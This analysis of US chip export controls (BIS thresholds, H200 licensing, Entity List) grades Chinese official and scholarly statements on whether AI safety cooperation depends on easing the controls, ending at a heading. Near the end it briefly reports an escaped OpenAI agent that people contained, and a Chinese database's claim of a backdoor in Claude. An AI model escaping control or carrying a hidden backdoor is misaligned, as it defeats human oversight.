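# US chip controls in China's messaging on AI safety cooperation

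## Which US restrictions and which talks are in dispute?

The United States restricts the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China and has revised those restrictions several times since October 2022. Over the same years, the two countries have discussed AI safety through their governments and through private experts, including how to keep powerful systems from causing accidents, helping people make weapons or escaping human control. Chinese officials and scholars often raise the chip restrictions in discussions of safety. Some only protest them, while others argue that they hinder joint work. Listeners in Washington may take either remark as a demand for chips in exchange for cooperation. To judge whether it is one, readers need to know what the restrictions cover, who is speaking and in what kind of meeting.

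### How a chip control works

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. For AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and handles the licences. BIS sets performance thresholds, and any chip above them needs a licence for China. The main measure, total processing performance (TPP), is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the 2026 disputes, performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000.

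A licence requirement still allows sales that officials approve, and approval depends heavily on the review policy they apply. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse an application unless the exporter gives an unusually good reason to grant it. Under "case-by-case review", they judge each sale on its facts.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The original threshold combined a chip's processing power with the speed of its links to other chips, and Nvidia soon sold versions with slower links to China. In October 2023, BIS closed that gap by dropping the link-speed test and judging chips by their processing power and how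 densely they pack it. The China-wide licence requirement of 2022 stayed in place, according to a summary in the National Law Review.

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days. The rule extended chip licensing to the whole world and added a control on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of the most advanced models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted security conditions. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Most accounts date the rule's withdrawal from then, but it remained law until November 2026.

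The current terms for the H200 date from 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 and AMD sell the comparable MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to an analysis on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed on 15 January. For buyers in China and Macau, it moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 is below both limits, but Nvidia's leading Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer, are not.

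To get that review, an exporter must certify that the sale meets several conditions. It must not delay any order from an American customer. The total processing power of all units of a product sent to China may not exceed half that of the units US customers have received. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test every shipment on US soil, though it may test only a sample. The buyer must screen its own customers, and no military user or organisation on the Entity List (a blacklist, described below) may take part in the purchase or use the chips remotely.

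The rule does not include the 25% share. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes a parallel increase in US tariffs on chips defined by the same performance thresholds. The government probably collects its share through this tariff, since an H200 bound for China must first pass a test in the United States.

The cap of 75,000 chips per customer is not in the rule either. The Business Times' *US mulls capping Nvidia H200 sales at 75,000 per Chinese customer* reported in March 2026 that US officials were still discussing the cap, and that AMD's chips would count towards the same limit. By May, two unnamed people had told Reuters that it was part of the licensing terms for about ten approved Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance (Khaleej Times, *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*, 2026). In August, Tom's Hardware's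 *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* gave a figure of up to 100,000. Both numbers rest on press reports, and the Commerce Department declined to comment to Reuters, so 75,000 is best treated as likely rather than established.

Few of these chips reached China at first. None had arrived by mid-May, and one of Reuters' sources said that Chinese firms had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. In July the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent then received roughly 10,000 each. Tom's Hardware attributed the small size of these batches to China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, which approves every purchase and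 makes firms keep most of their US allowance outside the mainland. Meanwhile, Washington approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips in six months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), though this figure counts approvals, not deliveries. For at least part of 2026, then, Beijing limited H200s in mainland China more tightly than Washington did. This weakens the claim that US controls deprive Chinese laboratories of chips, though the claim is stronger for the Blackwell generation, which Washington still withholds.

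A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 tightened the controls again, this time on rented computing power. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best chips can use them remotely, in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Under the rule, which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out in detail, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent access to more than 12 million TPP. This threshold is a small fraction of what a leading laboratory uses. It equals the output of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a calculation relayed in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A foreign data centre that later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold needs authorisation for chips it already has, according to National Law Review's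 *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions, and rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

*US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that BIS released this rule just as Trump set off for China to meet President Xi Jinping. The rule took effect the day they met in Shenzhen.

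### What an Entity List entry does

The Entity List restricts exports to named organisations, while chip thresholds apply to a product whoever buys it. Once BIS has listed a foreign organisation, nobody may send it items covered by US export rules without a licence. For most Chinese entries, this applies to every covered item, including chips, laboratory instruments and non-public technology. Listing does not freeze the organisation's money or forbid Americans to meet its staff, although researchers may avoid contact anyway.

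A committee of officials from several departments decides which organisations go on the Entity List. It adds an organisation by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, according to the notice of 28 March 2025 in the Federal Register (2025). A single department can therefore block a removal, which makes delisting awkward for an American negotiator to promise.

Two Entity List entries from the AI field come up often in Chinese complaints. In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, and nine related companies. BIS said in the Federal Register (2025) and in its press release *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) that the companies advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Zhipu answered that the listing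 would not much affect its business and that it had always promoted AI with the highest safety standards, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, followed in March 2025, when BIS listed 80 organisations from several countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities*, 2025). BIS gave a more specific reason this time. It accused the academy, and a company listed alongside it, of acquiring or trying to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation, and of developing large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes. The academy called the decision unjustified and itself connected the listing to safety work, replying that its research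 was publicly accessible and that it had taken an active part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, 2025). While they stay on the list, neither Zhipu nor the academy can buy H200s through the channel opened in January 2026.

A US export-control listing has traditionally covered only the organisation it names, so a legally separate subsidiary could keep buying. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an Affiliates Rule that extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more; National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains how ownership is calculated. BIS soon suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027, the date to which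 the two governments have extended the truce. China's commerce ministry likewise said on 9 November that it would suspend its own export controls on 16 US entities for two more months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Washington and Beijing therefore bargain over export controls in their trade talks, but that alone is not evidence about AI safety cooperation.

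### Which talks, and who speaks for China

Diplomats call talks between governments Track I. The US and Chinese governments held their first dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to open a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After the two leaders met in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent's department had helped draft that week's chip rule (NDTV, *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*).

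Track 1.5 dialogues mix officials with private experts, and the officials usually attend in a personal capacity. In the related field of cyber security, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, began such a dialogue in 2009 with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state research body in Beijing. Track II dialogues include only private participants. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have brought American and Chinese experts together in this format since 2019 to discuss AI in military affairs. People use the two labels loosely, and it can be unclear which one applies when a participant is a retired general or a professor who advises a ministry.

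The public usually learns about a closed government meeting from readouts, the summaries that each side publishes separately. The two readouts may differ or come out at different times. China's readout of the Shenzhen meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. NDTV noted that Washington had not yet published anything at that point.

Two ministries make most of the official Chinese statements relevant here, and statements from either commit the government. The Foreign Ministry, including its spokespeople and embassies, covers diplomacy, including AI governance. The Ministry of Commerce covers trade and export controls, both US and Chinese.

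State-linked scholars at university centres speak unofficially, but within limits the state sets. The best known in this field are at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, which former vice foreign minister Fu Ying long led, and Fudan University's Center for American Studies in Shanghai. A proposal from one of these scholars may be a ministry's way of testing reactions or just the author's own idea, and outsiders can rarely tell which.

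The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) covers both "safety" and "security", so a translator has to choose one, and readers of an English readout see only that choice. In English, AI safety usually means preventing accidents and loss of control, while security suggests hostile attackers or the interests of the nation. A Chinese speaker who says that chip controls damage AI 安全 could mean that laboratories lack the means to test dangerous models, or that the country depends on a foreign supplier that may cut it off.

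### Complaint, obstacle claim, condition

Linkage here means tying progress on AI safety to movement on export controls. It comes in three grades, each illustrated with an invented sentence.

- **Complaint:** "We firmly oppose the American restrictions on chip sales."
- **Obstacle claim:** "The restrictions on chips make it harder for our scientists to work together on AI safety."
- **Condition:** "We will hold no further talks on AI safety until the United States lifts its restrictions on chips."

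A speaker who makes a complaint asks for nothing in return. An obstacle claim is about cause and effect, so evidence can support or contradict it. A condition is a negotiating position, and it is tested by whether the speaker really stays away from talks when the other side doesn't meet it.

When BIS opened the way for the H200 in January 2026, Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said that China opposed "blocking and restricting China" because it disrupts supply chains, according to iTnews' *US approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*. This was a complaint that did not involve AI safety. The commerce ministry went further in November, when it threatened countermeasures against the new US curbs if the two sides could not reach a resolution. That threat was conditional, but it was a threat of trade retaliation. Beijing would be placing a condition on safety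 cooperation only if it threatened to stay away from the AI talks.

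## What do Chinese officials say about the controls when they speak of AI safety?

Chinese officials often protest against US chip controls and talk about AI safety, but they seldom do both in the same statement. Their most prominent public statements between October 2023 and November 2026 include many complaints about the controls. One remark comes close to saying that the controls obstruct cooperation on AI safety, but no statement makes that cooperation conditional on easing them.

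### Protests against new chip rules

China's commerce ministry protested on 18 October 2023, a day after Washington tightened its chip thresholds. A spokesperson accused the United States of overstretching national security and of "unilateral bullying", according to Business Today's *China accuses US of abusing export control on semiconductors* (2023), and argued that the controls damage market rules in a highly globalised industry. The ministry wanted the controls removed, according to Xinhua's *Beijing opposes US curbs on semiconductors to China* (2023). It complained about trade without offering anything in return or threatening to withhold cooperation on AI safety.

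President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on the same day. Global Times' *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) contrasted the initiative's openness with an American "blockade". The state-run newspaper drew this contrast itself, though a reader could easily attribute it to the government. In the foreign ministry statement it quoted, a spokesperson offered cooperation "with all sides" on AI governance and did not mention chips.

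In January 2025 the foreign ministry itself linked the controls to AI safety, when a reporter asked its spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the new AI Diffusion Rule. After the usual points about national security and supply chains, Guo said that Washington was splitting the world into tiers "to maintain its supremacy", and that its real purpose was to deprive developing countries, including China, of the right to progress. In the ministry's English version, he said this "roadblock strategy" "hurts the global common interest of promoting AI for good" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025*, 2025). *China voices opposition to US new export rules* (Mo, 2025) translates the phrase as "obstacle strategy".

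Despite that word, Guo's reply was a complaint joined to an obstacle claim about development, not safety. He said the controls obstruct the technological development of poorer countries. "AI for good" (智能向善) is a Chinese slogan that covers useful applications as well as harmless ones, and the Chinese contributions to AI governance that Guo listed were mostly about capacity-building. He did not mention accidents, misuse, loss of control or joint research. The commerce ministry objected the same day on more practical grounds, saying that the rule interfered with other countries' normal trade with China, according to Xinhua's *China says to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions* (2025).

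Later protests were again about trade. On 4 June 2026, the commerce ministry's He Yongqian answered a question about US moves to close "regulatory loopholes" in the chip rules. She spoke of Chinese companies' interests and semiconductor supply chains but did not mention AI, according to Xinhua's *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026).

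The protests on 17 November 2026 against the new US rule on remote access to chips were angrier. Xinhua's *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026) reported that Guo called the rule "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction, a Chinese term for applying US law beyond US borders. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said that such practices "deviate from the important consensus reached by the two heads of state". By then the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI, among other things, so the ministry may have been hinting that the rule put the dialogue at risk, but it could equally have meant the trade truce. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* does not mention the AI dialogue, so the statement is counted here as a complaint, not as a threat to the dialogue.

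### Speeches and interviews about AI governance

Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking leader, came closest to calling the controls an obstacle to AI safety. On 26 July 2025 he opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, by proposing a global AI cooperation organisation and calling on countries to coordinate on both development and security. Reuters' *China's Premier Li Proposes Global AI Cooperation Organisation* (2025) reported that he also named an insufficient supply of AI chips and restrictions on talent exchange as bottlenecks. In the article, this remark comes right after his concern about regulating AI's growing risks. Li did not name the United States, but he warned that "restrictions and controls" would leave AI to a few countries and companies, according to Okaz's Arabic report *وسط سباق مع أمريكا.. الصين تقود إنشاء منظمة لتطوير الذكاء الاصطناعي*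 (2025). Sobhan's *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (2025) quoted him as saying that AI could become an "exclusive game".

The grade depends on what Li thought the bottlenecks were holding back. If he meant the regulation of AI's risks, he was making an obstacle claim about safety. But he more likely meant the development of AI and was repeating Guo's January argument more gently, because a country needs chips and engineers to build AI, and the warning about an exclusive game concerns who gets to use it. The reporter may also have changed the order of Li's remarks. On either reading, Li set no condition. He told the same audience that China was willing "to offer more Chinese solutions", according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025).

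A speech from the following year supports the reading about development. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, spoke in Xi'an on 21 August 2026 to an audience that included the UN's deputy secretary-general. The ministry published the full text, *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (2026), so the order of the argument here is Sun's own. In his first point, on openness and innovation, he called on countries to keep supply chains stable and to "effectively break resource bottlenecks for all countries".

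In his second point, on safety, Sun said that some AI models reportedly could attack critical infrastructure, and he asked countries to work together against misuse. He did not mention chips, resources or the United States there. He also said, "When security is not guaranteed, there will not be any development." To claim that the controls obstruct safety work, an official would need to argue the reverse, that restricting development weakens safety. Sun drew heavily on a speech that Xi had given in Shanghai the month before. Xi called in that speech for measures "to forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by MIRI, an American research institute that favours international limits on AI.

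In May 2026, on the eve of President Trump's visit to Beijing, Newsweek published an interview with Ambassador Xie Feng, *China Ambassador Talks Trump Visit, Iran War and 'Chinamaxxing'* (O'Connor, 2026). Asked about AI, Xie said that the two countries should "engage in a race to the top", put equal emphasis on development and security, and "check brakes before setting off". *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina, interpreted this as a call for a race to the top on safety. The remark about brakes supports that reading, but the sentence as a whole is broader. "Development and security" (发展和安全) is a stock official pairing, and its second term, *ānquán*, can mean either "safety" or "security".

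Xie added that the world wanted neither an AI "Iron Curtain" nor "attempts at technological enclosure". This was probably a muted complaint about the chip controls, among other things. He was blunter about trade and competition elsewhere in the interview. He hoped that the US would "completely remove the unilateral tariffs and other restrictive measures", and he objected to countries that seek an advantage over rivals by "tying their hands".

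In April 2024, Ambassador Xie Feng compared the controls to a race in which the United States wears high-tech track shoes and makes the other runners go barefoot, according to China Daily's *Ambassador Xie Feng*. He said the United States had pressed other countries to stop selling China lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. In his 2026 answer on AI, he still spoke of a race but no longer mentioned the shoes.

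### Statements on the new AI dialogue

At a briefing on 15 May 2026, after the Beijing summit, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered separate questions about AI and chip controls without linking the two subjects (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 15, 2026*, 2026). A Japanese broadcaster asked whether the leaders had agreed on anything about AI, and Guo replied in one sentence that all parties should promote open and inclusive AI. The New York Times later asked whether the leaders had discussed export controls on semiconductors. Guo said that China had already made clear "its principled position on U.S. export of chips to China".

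Four days later Guo confirmed that the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue between the two governments. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, quotes him as saying that China and the United States, as "two leading AI powers", needed to work together on AI's development and governance. He did not mention the controls then or on 28 September, when he called the dialogue "an important pathway" towards AI for good and for all. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that he described it as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". He was describing the whole relationship, though an American negotiator might take "fairness" as a reference to chips. He set no condition that Washington had to meet before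 talks could go on, and neither of his statements about the dialogue amounts to even a complaint about the controls.

The commerce ministry has also spoken about the AI dialogue, because the two governments made it part of their trade negotiations. The first session took place during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, held in the US in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead both the trade talks and the AI dialogue. They agreed to hold the next session before the end of November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The same negotiators therefore handle both AI safety and chips, though the arrangement does not tie one to the other.

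On 20 October 2026, after Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, China's commerce ministry made the public statement that most resembles a condition for cooperation. In a single sentence, it urged the United States to "revoke relevant discriminatory restrictive measures" and said it hoped Washington would "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

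The grade depends on the word "and", which the ministry used to join two requests, the second of which was for Washington to use the dialogue more. "Until" or "only if" would have set a condition. The ministry objected to the order to the agencies and to sanctions on Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets, but did not discuss chips. It said the order disrupts cooperation on AI, but specified "normal commercial cooperation".

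### Which audiences hear about chips

| Date | Speaker | Subject or occasion | US chip controls | AI safety or governance | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Oct 2023 | Commerce ministry | New chip rules | Named | Absent | Complaint |
| 14 Jan 2025 | Guo Jiakun | AI Diffusion Rule | Named | Governance only | Complaint; obstacle claim about development |
| 26 Jul 2025 | Li Qiang | Shanghai AI conference | Chip shortage, no country named | Both | Possible obstacle claim |
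| 12 May 2026 | Xie Feng | Newsweek interview, answer on AI | Alluded to | Both | Muted complaint |
| 15 May 2026 | Guo Jiakun | Beijing summit | Mentioned in a separate answer | Governance only | Complaint by reference |
| 19 May 2026 | Guo Jiakun | New AI dialogue | Absent | Governance only | None |
| 4 Jun 2026 | Commerce ministry | Chip "loopholes" | Named | Absent | Complaint |
| 21 Aug 2026 | Sun Xiaobo | Meeting with UN official | "Resource bottlenecks" only | Both | None |
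| 28 Sep 2026 | Guo Jiakun | AI dialogue | Absent | Governance only | None |
| 20 Oct 2026 | Commerce ministry | US order against Chinese AI | Absent; other restrictions named | Both | Complaint with appeal |
| 17 Nov 2026 | Commerce ministry | Remote-access rule | Named | Absent | Complaint; trade threat |

Officials referred directly to US chip controls on five of these occasions, each time in response to a new chip rule or a reporter's question about chips. When they spoke to international audiences about AI risks or governance, they used general words such as "enclosure" and "bottlenecks", or did not mention the subject. Officials sometimes bring up AI governance when they protest about chips, as in January 2025, but they hardly ever name the controls when they discuss safety.

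The format of press briefings partly explains this. Spokespeople answer the question they get, and reporters usually ask about one thing at a time. On 16 November 2026 the foreign ministry's Mao Ning called for international cooperation on AI governance, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026), and a day later her colleague Guo denounced the chip rule. Sun's speech is better evidence because no reporter chose its topics. He left the controls out of his passage on safety, though he had room to raise them and an audience likely to sympathise.

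### Four arguments in the protests

Chinese officials most often object that the controls harm supply chains. The commerce ministry raised this objection in 2023 and again in June and November 2026, and the foreign ministry did so in January 2025. The argument is economic, since a disrupted chip market may cost companies a great deal without making any AI system harder to test.

The argument that countries have an equal right to develop is aimed more at poorer countries. Guo made it most fully in January 2025, and Li's warning about an exclusive game is part of the same argument. On 5 June 2026 Mao Ning said that AI is not "the exclusive domain of major countries", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). The argument is about fairness. An official could connect it to safety by arguing that countries without computing power cannot check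 the systems they import, but none of these officials did.

Guo's accusation of hegemony, which the foreign ministry's English transcript translates as "supremacy", concerns American motives. If Beijing believes that Washington uses national security as a pretext in chip policy, it may also suspect American safety proposals, which would matter for cooperation. But Guo used the accusation only to condemn the Diffusion Rule.

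The argument that the controls harm trust bears most directly on safety talks, because each side must disclose things there that the other could exploit. Chinese officials make this argument less clearly than any other. They come closest when they accuse Washington of departing from the two leaders' consensus, but they do not say which part they mean.

China's own export policy limits the force of these arguments. On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned or restricted exports, including technology that lets AI write and modify malicious code by itself. The ministry said the measures would prevent misuse, keep AI under human control and advance international AI governance, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national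 security risks* reported that models with two trillion or more parameters could also face restrictions.

Beijing therefore accepts that export controls can serve safety, so it can't consistently argue that they inherently harm safety cooperation. It can still object that the American controls are too broad or single out China, and its own draft exempts technology that is already public and promises automatic licences for some joint research.

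### What officials may say in private

Public statements are weak evidence of what negotiators demand in private. When Guo referred the New York Times to China's "principled position", he neither confirmed nor denied that Xi had raised chips with Trump. A government may keep a demand private so that it can drop it later without embarrassment, or protest loudly for domestic readers about something it has stopped pressing in the talks. Public silence has been even less informative since September 2026, because under the dialogue's current arrangement He Lifeng could ask Bessent for chips and discuss AI incidents with him in the same afternoon, and neither ministry's spokesperson would have to mention it.

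## How do state-linked scholars argue that the controls harm safety cooperation?

Chinese scholars connect chips with AI safety more openly than Chinese officials do. From February 2025 to September 2026, several published essays in English that partly blame US restrictions for how little the two countries cooperate on safety. Most argue that the restrictions destroy trust. Some add that the restrictions are unfair to the countries they shut out or damage research.

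### The argument from trust

The fullest version comes from Xiao Qian (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*. Xiao is deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Washington has come to see AI as a matter of national security and China's AI as a threat, and it restricts China accordingly.
2. Many people in China therefore believe that American talk of security hides an intention to hold the country back.
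3. AI systems are opaque and change quickly, so neither government can easily check what the other intends.
4. Beijing therefore cannot tell a sincere safety proposal from an attempt to slow China down, and first considers whether the proposal would help the Americans.
5. Chinese diplomats tend to regard trust as a precondition for cooperation, whereas Western ones expect to build it gradually through rules and transparency.
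6. So the two countries rarely turn their shared fears of accidents and misuse into joint work.

This essay, which Xiao published in March 2026, does not mention chips or export controls. She named the controls two months later in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, alongside investment restrictions and technology alliances. She therefore treats the controls as one of several signs of American hostility. She does not blame Washington alone, and acknowledged in an earlier essay, *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?*, that Chinese policies such as Made in China 2025, a plan to build up high-tech industry, had fed American fears.

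Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, supports the second premise. He said the Chinese "naturally view" any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

The fifth premise is weaker, because Beijing does not always wait for trust before it cooperates. In November 2024, when distrust was already deep, Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, although this statement of principle required little of either side. Xiao herself thinks that AI is changing the Chinese habit of waiting for trust, because an accident with a powerful system could hurt both countries whether or not they trust each other.

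### A poisoned atmosphere and a test of sincerity

Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, gave a looser version of the argument at an event beside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) said that consistent American efforts to block China's technological progress were "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation". She described two levels of Chinese concern about AI safety, systems already in use and future risks, and suggested geopolitical interference as a third. On this view, American policy is itself a safety problem. She recalled telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that if countries used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

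Fu argued that the bad atmosphere hinders cooperation, though she did not mention chips or ask for anything in exchange. Her claim is hard to test because she did not name a joint project that the atmosphere had prevented. She also said that leading Chinese scientists keep in close touch with foreign colleagues and broadly agree with them about safety. If so, the bad atmosphere affects governments more than laboratories.

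After the May 2026 summit, three research assistants at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance in Shanghai linked chips more closely to the AI talks. Their paper, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. This fits Xiao's third premise, because Beijing can see whether chips arrive even if it can't read American intentions.

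Chip sales would be a poor test of sincerity about safety, however. Washington might sell more chips only for the revenue, or refuse to sell them while genuinely fearing an AI accident. The Fudan researchers interpret the H200 approvals as a compromise between keeping the Chinese market and denying China a stable supply of computing power, which doesn't involve safety. Beijing can also hold up deliveries, and the researchers say it worries about tampering during the American tests, so a missing shipment doesn't show which side was insincere.

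The researchers add that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access. This remark is about the terms on which China would buy chips, not a condition on safety talks. Just before it, they say that China seems willing to discuss AI safety.

### The September article on reciprocal restrictions

By September 2026, Xiao worried that new restrictions on both sides would wreck the planned AI dialogue. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), she cited examples from the preceding months. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a strong model, Kimi K3, Bessent suggested sanctions on Chinese AI firms, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. The United States restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a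 backdoor in Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.

Xiao called this a possible "cycle of escalation" and criticised both governments. Washington wants to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls. Beijing asks for substantive technical talks but has not published an agenda for them, so the Americans have been able to propose most of the topics.

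She then came closer to setting a condition than in her other essays. She wrote that progress in official talks probably depends on "a minimum level of mutual confidence", and that it would help if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. She did not ask Washington to remove existing ones.

### Sun Chenghao's proposal to separate the issues

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the same Tsinghua centre, would rather keep chips out of the AI talks. He told Agence France-Presse in May 2026 that discussing chip exports in separate meetings "may help create a better atmosphere", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Like Fu, he worries about the atmosphere, but he proposes changing the agenda, whereas she criticises American policy.

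Sun Chenghao's programme for cooperation in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026) leaves out the chip controls. He proposed that the two countries persuade Britain, France and Russia to accept human control over nuclear weapons. He also wanted China and the US to agree on ways to classify AI risks and to see themselves as "co-risk bearers". He too mentioned a lack of strategic trust, but attributed the difficulty to the secrecy around nuclear weapons and the problem of verifying arms control, which easing the chip controls would do little to address.

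In September he divided US-China relations on AI into competition, including chips and export controls, and shared risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Some Americans want a similar division. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose keeping export controls "off the table" in the AI talks.

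Separate meetings on trade and AI could stop either side from treating safety measures as something to trade for chips. But Beijing would learn nothing new about American intentions from them, and officials who suspect a trap would probably still suspect one. Separating the talks is also harder when He Lifeng and Bessent lead both.

### Fairness and capability

The fairness argument is that a country should accept rules on a technology only if it has access to the technology and a say in the rules. On this view, China should not have to follow AI rules that the United States writes with its allies while denying China advanced chips.

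None of these scholars makes the whole argument. Xiao comes closest in her March essay, where she says that some countries are consolidating rules through alliances and excluding many others, including China. She objects to who writes the rules, but does not say that China may ignore them because it lacks chips. She concludes that exclusion makes the world's management of AI risk less effective.

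Fairness also matters more for some rules than others. China could reasonably object to a limit on training large models if the limit would preserve an American lead that the chip controls helped create. It would have less reason to reject a rule against helping terrorists make biological weapons, because it would benefit from that rule even if it could get no more American chips.

The simplest capability argument is that researchers need computing power to test advanced models and study how they fail, so a country with fewer chips does less safety work. None of the essays makes this argument either. *Divergence without divorce* (Chen and Chen, 2025) makes a related one, that American restrictions split the research world and push developers towards separate software and hardware. The two countries would then have fewer shared standards and less trust in each other's systems, which would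 harm "both innovation and safety". Chen Dingding is a professor of international relations at Jinan University in Guangzhou and heads the Intellisia Institute, a think tank where Chen Yingfan is a researcher.

Their example is access to TensorFlow and PyTorch, American software packages for building AI systems. This example is weak because both packages are open-source and can be downloaded freely. Their broader point about standards is more plausible. If engineers build systems on incompatible hardware and software, a safety test designed for one system may need changes to work on another. That would make safety research harder to share, but not impossible.

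Chen and Chen also give evidence against the simple capability argument. They say that Huawei matched the performance of Western alternatives by linking hundreds of its own chips in one system. Xiao makes a similar point about models in her September article. She recounts that people contained an escaped OpenAI agent with help from an open-source model made by Z.ai, which is on the Entity List under its older name, Zhipu. If Chinese laboratories are this capable under the controls, it is harder to argue that they lack the means for safety work. However, these essays offer little evidence on whether the controls have slowed that work.

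### Does any of them state a condition?

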